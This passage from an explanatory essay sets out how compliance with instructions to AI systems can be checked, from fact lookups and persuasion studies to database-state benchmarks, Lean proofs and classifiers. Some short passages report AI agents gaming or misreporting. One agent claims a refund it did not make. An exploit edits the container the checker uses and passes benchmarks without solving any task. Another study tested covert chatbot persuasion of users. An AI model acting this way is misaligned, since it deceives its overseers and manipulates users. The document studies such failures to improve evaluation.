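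One reply to Bender and Koller is that text contains indirect evidence about meaning. Programmers write lines such as `assert x == 3`, which usually hold, and people tend to write true sentences. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines how much a system could learn from such evidence. The system can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always receives the correct answer. It must represent each expression so that a program can use the representations to tell whether two expressions are equal in any given context.

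This is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as in simple arithmetic. The system goes through all strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one has the same value as the given expression, and represents the expression by the position of the first match. Paraphrases such as "2+6" and "4+4" get the same position because they both equal 8.

The method can fail when an expression's value depends on context. Merrill and colleagues built a family of languages in which a function `leq()` returns `n < M`. Each program sets its own n, but M is a hidden number fixed for the whole language and may be infinite.

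1. Suppose M is infinite. Then `leq()` equals `True` in every program.
2. The system asks about finitely many values of n, the largest of them 1,000, and each time it learns that the two are equal.
3. If M were 1,001, it would have received exactly the same answers, so it would have stored the same representations.
4. But when n is 2,000, `leq()` is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,001. The same representations can't be right for both languages.

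Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect a similar result to hold. Their proof also requires the system to make no mistakes in any context, however large n is. If n has a maximum, the system can learn what it needs to know about M by asking a number of questions that grows only logarithmically with that maximum. A length limit on the texts therefore removes the impossibility, as it does for apologies and formal languages.

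In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference, the connection between words and things. People understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine can exist. They can also recognise unfamiliar kinds of postage stamp, such as one made of glass or one that exists only online, because they know how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery. On this view, a word's meaning comes mainly from its role among other concepts, and text contains evidence about those roles because the people who wrote it had those concepts. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut, but they treat this as a gap in its concept of a coconut rather than a complete lack of meaning.

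Constraint (c) seems to suit this account better than coconuts do. To see that "a stronger box would have prevented this" admits fault, a reader doesn't need to recognise a box, but does have to know how preventing damage relates to causing it and being responsible for it.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that language models' outputs have no literal meaning because the models lack the intentions needed to resolve ambiguity. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" and "her" could each refer to Sita or Maya, and only the speaker's intention settles which reading is right. The shop's reply could be ambiguous in the same way: "The courier told our packer that he had dropped the kettle." If "he" is the packer, the shop admits fault.

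However, their conclusion makes little difference to checking. They accept that people can get true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's outputs, and constraint (c) depends on how a competent reader would understand the reply. A customer who reads an admission in the shop's email can hold the shop to it whether or not the model intended anything.

Others argue that models can refer to things. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* describes two such views. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words in training data have histories of use by people who were referring to things, and that models inherit this connection. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that reference doesn't need direct contact with the world. They require a model's internal states to carry information about the world, and a selection process, such as training, to have given the states that function. *On the Semantics of Large Language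 Models* (2025) argues that the answer depends on the theory of meaning. If meaning also includes what Gottlob Frege called sense, the way an expression presents a thing, one can argue that models have it.

Experiments have narrowed the dispute a little. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* reviews work showing that language models' numerical representations of words can be mapped onto vision models' representations closely enough to retrieve visual concepts from text alone. This suggests that text preserves much of the structure of the visible world, although Bender and Koller could reply that the mapping itself connects the words to images.

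*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) tested language models on an English construction that sets two things on a scale, as in "She can't boil an egg, let alone cook dinner". Models with about 400 million parameters learned the construction's meaning, but much later in training than its form. Smaller models, and models trained on about as much text as a person encounters, were still clearly better at form than meaning at the end of training.

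**The limits of an utterance without its context.** Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, measured how much a speaker's words reveal about the intended meaning. Let M be the meaning, U the utterance and C the context, which includes the earlier conversation. The uncertainty about M that remains after reading U alone is

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

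The first term on the right is ambiguity that remains even when the context is known, and the second is the uncertainty that only context can remove. If there are k possible meanings, with k greater than 2, and a reader of U alone recovers the right one with probability p, then

p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log(k − 1)

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p. A simpler case shows the idea. If "Next time we will use a bigger box" is an admission in seven out of ten conversations, nobody who sees only that sentence can classify it correctly more than 70% of the time on average. More training data wouldn't help, and a human reader would face the same limit.

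Cheng and Cotterell tested this on 904,996 short lines from Chinese television subtitles, about a fifth of which left out a pronoun that viewers could work out from the scene. They estimated that no system could identify the pronoun from the line alone more than about 93% of the time. A simple rule that used the pronoun if it was there and otherwise guessed "I" was right 85% of the time, and six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters did little better. The theorem guarantees that no model can exceed the true maximum, so the models' small gain over the simple rule is the more informative result. Larger models might come closer to the maximum.

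The shop can fix this by giving the checker the customer's email as well as the reply. The checker could still be wrong if the customer had asked for the bigger box over the phone.

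## Instructions that depend on facts or on effects

A checker can use the customer's email to help interpret the shop's reply, but not to verify that the reply is true. Constraint (d), the correct refund deadline, depends on the day the kettle arrived. Constraint (e) depends on what the customer does after she reads the reply. No checker can determine whether either constraint is met from the correspondence alone, however well it interprets English.

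### Checks that take the world as an input

A checker can test a constraint on form by computing a function f(y) of the text y, but for a constraint on facts it has to compute f(y, w), where w is the relevant part of the state of the world. A constraint depends on facts if some text y passes in one possible state w and fails in another state w′. In (d), the right deadline depends on the delivery date, so the reply that names 14 March passes for one delivery date and fails for another.

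Whether a reply is correct can also change while its text stays the same. "Joe Biden" was a correct reply to "Name the current US president" on 19 January 2025 but was wrong two days later. A benchmark that stored "Joe Biden" as the answer would have started to fail correct replies without any change to its code. Its developer could have the code look up the answer at each check, but the code would also need the date when the model wrote the reply. It is simpler to ask who was president on a particular date, because that answer doesn't change.

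Checking a fact takes two steps, which we can write as f(y, w) = lookup(extract(y), w). The first step finds the claim in the text and the second compares it with the world. For (d), the second step is one line of Python:

```
stated == delivered[order] + timedelta(days=30)
```

The first step is harder because it depends on meaning. A developer might try to skip it by searching the reply for "14 March". That search would reject the correct reply "You have 30 days from the day the kettle arrived" and accept the wrong reply "Refunds close on 7 March, but you can use this discount code until 14 March".

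The shop can make the deadline easy to extract by having the model put it in a separate field, which code reads and inserts into the email. The rest of the email could still contradict the field, for example by adding that any time in spring will be fine.

Code can do the lookup easily only when someone keeps the relevant facts in a form it can query. The shop has a table of delivery dates, but probably no table showing whether its boxes were strong enough. Some checkers send such questions to a language model with a search tool. Code that uses the shop's records checks the reply against those records, which can be wrong. If the courier scanned the parcel on 12 February but handed it over on the 13th, the code approves a deadline that is a day too early.

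### What internal consistency can catch

A checker can find some factual errors without any records, because they make the text contradict itself. For example, a reply might give 12 February as the delivery date, 30 days as the refund period and 20 March as the deadline, which is more than 30 days after delivery. But if the kettle arrived on 5 February, a reply that gives 12 February, 30 days and 14 March is wrong even though its dates are consistent.

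Financial statements are good for testing such checks because accounting rules connect many of their figures. In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) used data from the annual reports of 43 large US companies to produce one clean set of statements for each. A program then made 1,942 faulty sets by changing one figure in each, usually by 0.5% to 20%.

A rule-based checker tested 15 relationships, such as assets = liabilities + equity, and flagged a set if the two sides differed by more than a chosen threshold. At the tightest threshold, 0.01%, it flagged none of the clean sets and found 52.8% of the errors.

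| Where the error is | Example | Faulty sets | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two statements | closing cash differs from the cash on the balance sheet | 738 | 100% |
| In a single figure, to test the size of error | one figure is 3% too high | 172 | 32.0% |
| In a sum within one statement | current assets don't add up to their total | 516 | 31.0% |
| Between two years | last year's closing balance differs from this year's opening balance | 516 | 14.2% |

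The 15 rules raised no false alarms because the clean data satisfied them by construction. Panda dropped companies whose source data was inconsistent and calculated some missing figures from the others, for example total liabilities as total assets minus equity. The result therefore doesn't show how often the same rules would raise false alarms on raw filings.

At the 0.01% threshold, the size of an error made almost no difference to whether the checker found it. The checker found an error if one of its rules used the altered figure and missed it otherwise.

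Adding rules didn't solve the problem. With 30 relationships, the checker found every error but also flagged every clean set. One of the extra rules required spending on equipment to equal total cash from investing. That total also includes acquisitions and sales of investments, which the extracted data left out, so on clean data the two sides could differ by more than 1,000%.

Panda also tested language models, but in 119 of the faulty sets they weren't shown the altered figure. The text they received was identical to the clean text, so no function of the text alone could have distinguished the two. Panda left these cases out of the models' scores. When given a checklist of common relationships, nine of the 14 models flagged at least 95% of the clean statements. One model flagged no clean statements. It found every error when the altered figures kept telltale decimals, and 79.0% when Panda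 rounded them as a real report would.

Even a complete set of rules would miss a false figure that is entered consistently. Suppose a company invents a $10 million sale on credit. Ignoring tax, the sale adds $10 million to revenue, net income, retained earnings and the money customers owe the company. Assets and equity rise by the same amount, so the balance sheet still balances. The cash flow statement starts with net income, which is $10 million higher, and subtracts the $10 million that customers haven't paid, so cash doesn't change. The statements satisfy every rule, so an auditor would have to contact the supposed customer to discover that there was no sale.

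### Austin's three acts

Facts are in principle available when the checker runs, but effects may not have happened yet. In *How to Do Things with Words*, a set of lectures published in 1962, the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished what a speaker says, what the speaker does in saying it, and the effects the speaker brings about by saying it.

| Austin's term | Meaning | In the kettle reply |
|---|---|---|
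| Locutionary act | saying something with a certain meaning | writing that the shop is sorry and will refund the customer |
| Illocutionary act | what the speaker does in saying it | apologising; promising a refund |
| Perlocutionary act | what the speaker brings about by saying it | calming the customer; keeping her custom |

The shop can apologise or promise by writing "we apologise" or "we promise", but it can't keep a customer by writing "we hereby keep you as a customer".

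Constraint (c) is about the first two acts. A competent reader can usually tell from the correspondence whether the shop has apologised, but the circumstances matter too. Austin pointed out that acts like promising can misfire, and a promise of a refund may not bind the shop if the sender had no authority to make it. Constraint (e) is about the third act, which also depends on the customer. She may understand the apology and accept that it is sincere, but still buy her next kettle somewhere else.

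### Measuring effects on readers

To find out whether a reply keeps customers, the shop has to send it to some. Let R(r, y) be 1 if reader r stays with the shop after receiving reply y, and 0 otherwise. Some customers would stay whatever the shop wrote, so the shop should compare y with an alternative reply y₀. The effect on reader r is

R(r, y) − R(r, y₀)

but nobody can observe both terms, because each customer receives only one of the replies. What the shop can do is assign the replies at random to two large groups and compare the share of customers who stay. This estimates the average effect over readers. It doesn't show which customers stayed because of the reply.

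Detecting a small effect requires large groups. If 620 of 1,000 customers stay after receiving one reply and 580 of 1,000 stay after receiving another, the estimated effect is 4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 8.3 points, so the first reply may be no better than the second.

The shop could turn the rate into a pass or a fail by choosing a threshold, such as "at least 60% of customers who complain order again within a year". That would be a requirement on a standard reply, or on the model that writes the replies. Constraint (e) is about one email and one customer, and a rate of 62% only estimates how likely she is to order again.

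*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with real money. Participants had a text conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what donations achieve, and others talked to one of 18 professional canvassers. A control group had a conversation that wasn't about donating. People who talked to the model gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

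The experiment included 2,888 people, and their conversations could all have been different. The 21.3 pence is therefore a result for a model with certain instructions and a certain group of people. A checker couldn't use it to pass or fail any single transcript.

The result also depends on when it is measured. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate and detected no effect from either the model or the canvassers. In their experiments on political attitudes, the models' average effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. A constraint such as "persuade the reader" would need to include a date for measuring the effect.

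The choice of outcome also matters. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both attitudes and behaviour, partly to test whether effects on one predict effects on the other. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier work found the two can be uncorrelated. If the shop surveys its customer on whether she would buy from it again, her answer may be a poor predictor of whether she does.

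A text's effect on readers is also a poor test of whether its claims are true. In the attitude experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (r = 0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A reply with the wrong refund deadline could please a customer as much as one with the right deadline, at least until she tried to claim the refund.

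**Open and covert persuasion.** How a message reaches people can matter more than how persuasive it is in a test. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

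Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The covert result is an average over everyone in the group, so it could be small because the subject seldom came up, because the arguments had little effect when it did, or both.

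The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, arguing that the persuasive power seen in studies hasn't carried over to the real world. Such an effect would be hard to detect, since real campaigns rarely have a control group. Still, both arguments are reasons not to treat an effect measured in one setting as a fixed property of the text or the model.

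### Effects inside a recorded system

Some effects are much easier to check. Suppose the shop lets an agent issue refunds itself, and the instruction is to refund £34.99 on order 1042. The effect is a change in the shop's database, and code can check it by comparing the database before and after:

```
def check(before, after):
    expected = deepcopy(before)
    expected["orders"][1042]["refund"] = 34.99
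    return after == expected
```

This checker fails an agent that refunds the wrong order or the wrong amount. It also fails one that tells the customer it has made a refund when it hasn't. *Veritas*, a system that writes checkers automatically (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), gives priority to the database because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it.

Code can check this effect more easily than the tone of an apology. The database's designer already decided what counts as a refund and where to record it, so the checker doesn't have to extract a claim from prose. The shop's database will also record whether the customer orders another kettle, but that may take a year and happens only once. A test copy of the database changes immediately, and a developer can reset it and let another agent try the same task.

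Many agent benchmarks now work this way. According to *Counsel* (2026), τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, is scored by comparing the final database with a known goal state and checking that the agent told the customer any required information, such as a price. In the telecom tasks of its successor, τ²-bench, the customer as well as the agent can use tools, and the score depends on the final state of the customer's simulated device, according to *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026).

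A recent example is Thinkingbox-Bench, which Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) introduced in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. It has 507 tasks in areas such as retail, hotel bookings and car insurance. For each attempt:

1. The system resets the databases and starts a conversation between the agent and a simulated user.
2. The agent asks questions, looks up records and changes them with tools, following the company's written policy.
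3. When the conversation ends, code extracts what changed.
4. The task's checks, c₁ to cₘ, each return 1 or 0, and the final verdict is their product:

V = c₁(s, e, ρ) × c₂(s, e, ρ) × … × cₘ(s, e, ρ)

Here s is the final state, e is the set of changes, and ρ is the record of the attempt. One failed check makes the product 0. The agent may reach the right final state by any route, but it fails the task if it misses a change or makes an extra one.

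Each attempt either succeeds or fails, but one result is weak evidence about the next. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of attempts, but in all 20 attempts on only 47.53% of the tasks. Reliability is a rate, as it was for the shop's customers, but here a developer can estimate it by rerunning the same task.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, October 2026) shows how much checking only the reply can miss. It describes an agent that ran a $15.50 checkout twice. The agent's reply, its actions and their order all passed. Only the database check failed, because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155. For four of the systems tested, grading only the replies gave success rates 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points higher than using all the checks.

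### Where state checks go wrong

Somebody still has to turn the instruction into an expected state, and many mistakes occur at this step. The refund checker above compares the whole database, so the check fails if the agent makes the right refund and also adds a helpful note that the kettle arrived broken. The developer could instead compare only the refund and a list of records that must not change, but would have to decide in advance which other changes are harmless.

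The opposite mistake happens when the expected state is the same as the starting state. If the customer asks for a refund after the deadline, a good agent refuses and changes nothing. An agent that crashes also changes nothing, so it passes the check too.

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found both kinds of mistake when three experts reviewed 496 runs from four benchmarks.

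| Benchmark | How it scores a run | Runs reviewed | Verdicts the experts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench Retail | final database and statements in the conversation | 112 | 9.8% |
| BFCL v4 | tool calls and the state of a simulator | 200 | 20.0% |
| MCP-Atlas | a language model checks for expected claims | 89 | 13.5% |
| LiveMCPBench | a language model judges the run | 95 | 30.5% |

Of the 11 wrong verdicts on τ²-bench, eight were failures that should have been passes, and three were passes that should have been failures. In one of the three, the user asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without processing either return. The agent passed because the benchmark's expected result was an unchanged database, without the returns.

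Another run failed because the benchmark's stored answer was wrong. The user wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent made the right changes to the database and correctly answered $708, the sum of $402 and $306. But the checker crudely searched the reply for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights.

The table doesn't show that state checks are always more reliable than judges. BFCL v4 had a higher error rate than MCP-Atlas, partly because it compared fields that didn't matter to the task and failed runs over differences in punctuation. The benchmarks also had different tasks, and one tested a different agent, so their error rates aren't directly comparable.

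*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures, by agents that operate websites and desktop software. WorkArena checks particular records and fields in a business system, and the review found no wrong verdicts among its 24 runs. OSWorld checks the final state of a whole virtual computer, and 17.5% of its 57 verdicts were wrong, mostly because its checkers rejected valid alternative solutions. WebArena also matches the agent's answers and web addresses, and 21.7% of its 23 verdicts were wrong.

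This fits the idea that checking is easiest when the system has a few well-defined fields, but the samples are small. Finding no errors in 24 runs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%. Every run in the sample was a recorded failure, so the audit could not have found any false passes.

A state check also works only if the agent can't change the evidence. Zhang and colleagues report an exploit that scored 100% on three well-known benchmarks for coding and command-line tasks without solving any tasks. The official checkers ran their tests inside a container that the agent could modify, and they accepted the output as it was.

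Finally, a database doesn't contain everything the user asked for. An agent can issue the correct refund and then rudely tell the customer that it will take a year to arrive. Li and colleagues therefore add written criteria for the final reply in 30 of their 507 tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, checks records and files with code, some documents with string matching and structural rules, and things like the quality of a report with a language model.

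## Making meaning checkable by asking for a certificate

A model that writes "1,022,117 is not prime" leaves the checker to search for factors. If the model has to write "1,022,117 = 1,009 × 1,013" instead, the checker only has to do one multiplication. The two factors are a certificate, extra text that lets a simple checker confirm something it would otherwise have to work out.

A checker of this kind computes a function V(y, c) of the text y and the certificate c. It is sound if no certificate passes for a text that lacks the property, and complete if every text that has the property has a certificate that passes. For the truth of arithmetical sentences, no checker can be both. If one were, a program could try every certificate in order of length and would eventually answer yes for exactly the true sentences, which no program can do. Formal proof systems for arithmetic are designed to be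 sound rather than complete, so some true sentences have no proof in them. There is therefore no general checker for an instruction to write only true theorems, but there is one for an instruction to write a theorem with a formal proof.

### Checking a proof in Lean

Lean is a programming language for stating and proving theorems. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This check takes too many steps to do by hand, so a computer does it.

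The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* uses a very small theorem as an example: if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. One way to write it is

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line is the statement, where ∧ means "and" and → means "implies". The second line is the proof term. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a value of that type. Checking a proof is therefore a form of type checking, as in TypeScript. A small part of Lean called the kernel does the checking:

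1. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The term starts with `fun h =>`, which makes it a function, so the kernel gives its input h the type p ∧ q.
2. `h.right` is the second half of h, so it has type q. `h.left` is the first half and has type p.
3. `And.intro` takes a proof of A and a proof of B and returns a proof of A ∧ B. Here it receives proofs of q and p, in that order, so it returns a proof of q ∧ p.
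4. The whole function has type p ∧ q → q ∧ p. This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If the author had written `h.left h.right`, step 3 would have produced a proof of p ∧ q and the kernel would have rejected the term.

For longer proofs, people and models usually write tactics, which are commands that build the proof term. The kernel checks the finished term, so it doesn't matter how the author found it. Lean also accepts `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows that `sorry` closes any goal. But Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and `sorry` appears in that list (*Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*).

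### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, have real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that there was no paper, only a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish the Lean code.

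The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean.

| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it as part of Mathlib |
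| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two programs compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement, isolated in a separate file |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof |

Only the first answer depends on people's understanding of mathematics. The independent checkers were useful because the kernel is software and can have bugs, and Xena mentions an earlier one that affected its soundness. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

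Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files showed that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, so their proofs don't use `sorry`. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which six kernels accepted. Its theorem statements are identical to the originals, so nobody had to check their meaning again.

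The part that people did have to read is short. In slightly simplified notation, Mathlib's statement is

```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The statement means that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. A reader has to know why the exceptions are there. The negative even numbers are the trivial zeros. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point.

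The reader also has to trust the definition of `riemannZeta`. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that developed this part of Mathlib and proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. Results like this are evidence that the definitions are correct, because a wrong definition would usually make some known theorem impossible to prove.

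The Lean proof establishes that the hypothesis is true, but it doesn't make the argument easy to follow. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers, and the 265-page draft of 22 November still relies on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. If the instruction had been to write a proof that number theorists can follow, Lean could not have checked whether the proof met that requirement.

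### Faithful and unfaithful statements

A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the informal one it translates. The kernel can't test this, because it never sees the informal statement. Xena gives the example

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake would soon be found, since no proof of a false statement compiles. A mistranslation is more dangerous when it produces a true statement with a different meaning, because a valid proof then makes the translation look right.

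Some of these mistakes come from Lean's conventions, such as 2/0 = 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 = 0. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks on five collections of Lean problems and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a machine-checkable demonstration of the fault, such as a counterexample or a set of premises that can't all be true. The variants overlap, so these totals are not error rates.

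In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models make errors when translating 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two other models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each graded it at least 9 out of 10. Only GPT-5.2 graded the translations from the two newest systems. Reviewers then looked for real errors among the translations that compiled but failed the grading.

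| System | Compiled | Accepted as faithful | Rejections that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 54 of 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 3 of 29 |

The agent could run Lean, read the error messages and try again. Three people reviewed its rejected translations, and the majority found 54 of them wrong, or 27% of all its translations that compiled. One of the 54 was supposed to say that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the formal conditions without containing the identity. Across the agent's set-ups, access to Lean's error messages raised the share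 of translations that compiled by 49.3 percentage points, but graders rejected the translations behind 22.1 of those points, so the agent was often repairing the code at the expense of the meaning.

For the two newest models, most of the rejections were the grader's mistakes. But language models did this part of the review, and Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own translations. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations. The results suggest that the newest models rarely mistranslate a textbook statement, but don't provide an error rate.

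Statements that depend on the rest of a book are harder to check. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gave models 460 translations, along with the definitions and conventions the translations relied on, and asked them to mark every discrepancy. GPT-6 Astra, the best at finding defects, found all of them in only 34.3% of the faulty translations. People miss such defects too. One expert-made benchmark stated a theorem only for complex vector spaces, although the textbook meant real ones as well.

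Translation can also hide errors in a model's reasoning. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) put errors into correct reasoning steps and checked whether the translations became false. In one step, which assumed 3ˣ = 5, they changed the result from 45 to 51. The translator Kimina then declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from a false premise, so Lean could prove the wrong result. All four translators trained specially for the job often turned false steps into provable ones, while general-purpose models did this much less often.

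The theorem "checked in Lean" may also differ from the one in a paper's title. In October 2026 OpenAI published 290 results with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said it did.

### Final answers in a fixed format

Most certificates are much weaker than a formal proof. For math problems, developers often ask a model to put its final answer in a set place, where code can extract it and compare it with a stored answer. A pass confirms only that the two answers match under the checker's rules, so the reasoning could still be invalid or the stored answer wrong.

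A developer learns less from a failure, because a correct answer can take many forms. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers. On the hardest dataset they rejected 22%, and on general science questions more than 40%. The rules can fail to match equivalent answers such as 0.5π and 90°, or "3 hours" and "180 minutes". *TinyV* (2025) lists a correct answer that was rejected only because it had ∞ where the stored answer had +∞.

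How often a checker wrongly rejects an answer depends heavily on the software. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote stored answers in ways guaranteed to preserve their meaning, so every rejection was a mistake. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. This is consistent with the 14% figure, which is the share of correct answers that were rejected. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 problems right and the checker wrongly rejects 14% of those, or 112. The checker also rejects the 200 wrong answers, so 112 of its 312 rejections, or 36%, are mistakes. This share rises as the model gets more problems right.

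A developer can avoid most of these errors by asking only for whole numbers. For example, every answer on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination is a whole number from 0 to 999. But this restricts which problems the developer can set, and a model can still reach the right number through bad reasoning.

### Quotations and structured fields

A model can support a claim with an exact quotation, and code can check the quotation with `quote in source`. This confirms only that the source contains those characters. Suppose the shop's policy reads "Customers may return goods within 30 days of delivery. This does not apply to sale items." If the broken kettle was a sale item, a reply that promises a refund and quotes only the first sentence passes the check but is wrong. A genuine quotation also fails if it has a curly apostrophe in place of a straight one, and in Python an empty quotation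 passes for every source.

The quotation is still useful, because whoever judges the claim can start from one sentence and its surroundings instead of the whole policy.

Code can check the date in the refund deadline field against the shop's records, but this doesn't confirm that the rest of the email agrees with the field. A field that code can read isn't necessarily a certificate. The shop could require `"admits_fault": false` alongside every reply, but a model can easily write this next to an admission of fault. Two factors of 1,022,117, both greater than 1, do certify that it isn't prime, because a prime has no such factors.

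### Whether certificates only relocate the problem

Even with a certificate, somebody still has to judge whether a formal statement means the Riemann hypothesis, or whether a quotation supports a claim, but there can be far less to check. Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, asked for tools that reduce thousands of lines of AI-written proof to a theorem statement and definitions that people can check by hand. For the Riemann hypothesis, that meant checking one line and the definitions behind it instead of 17 million lines. Experts had also vetted the statement before the proof existed, and anyone can reuse it to check another proof.

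The remainder can be large. At the time of Xena's post, stating the Hodge conjecture took over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The author thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it. A classification with a wrong entry in its list of groups would probably be false, and so could not be proved.

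Asking for a proof that the apology admits fault hardly reduces the work, because someone would first have to define "admits fault" formally. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out that ambiguous language may have no single formal counterpart. The definition would have to settle in advance whether "We have since changed our boxes" is an admission, and the shop's lawyer and the customer disagree about that.

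## Classifiers and language models as checkers

Nobody has an exact definition of admitting fault, but people can label examples of it, and a program can learn from their labels. A program trained this way to sort texts into categories is called a classifier. Like the check for commas, it takes a string of characters as input, but it can sort texts by properties that depend on meaning, such as tone.

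They can do this because texts that share a property of meaning often share some features of form. Suppose the shop's staff label 2,000 old replies according to whether they admit fault. A simple classifier gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a reply, and reports an admission if the total is at least 1. Training adjusts the weights until the results match the labels as well as possible. The resulting weights might be 1.5 for "fault", −1.4 for "courier" and zero for the other words in these examples.

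| Reply | Total | Classifier | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We were at fault." | 1.5 | admission | admission |
| "The courier was at fault." | 0.1 | no admission | no admission |
| "The courier was not at fault. We were." | 0.1 | no admission | admission |

Language models have billions of weights and take word order into account, so they can learn what "not" does to a sentence. But any classifier with fixed weights and a fixed threshold divides all possible texts into two sets. Code can decide which set a text belongs to by running the classifier, so "scores at least 1 with these weights" is a property of form. The boundary between the sets is learned, and training on different labels would move it.

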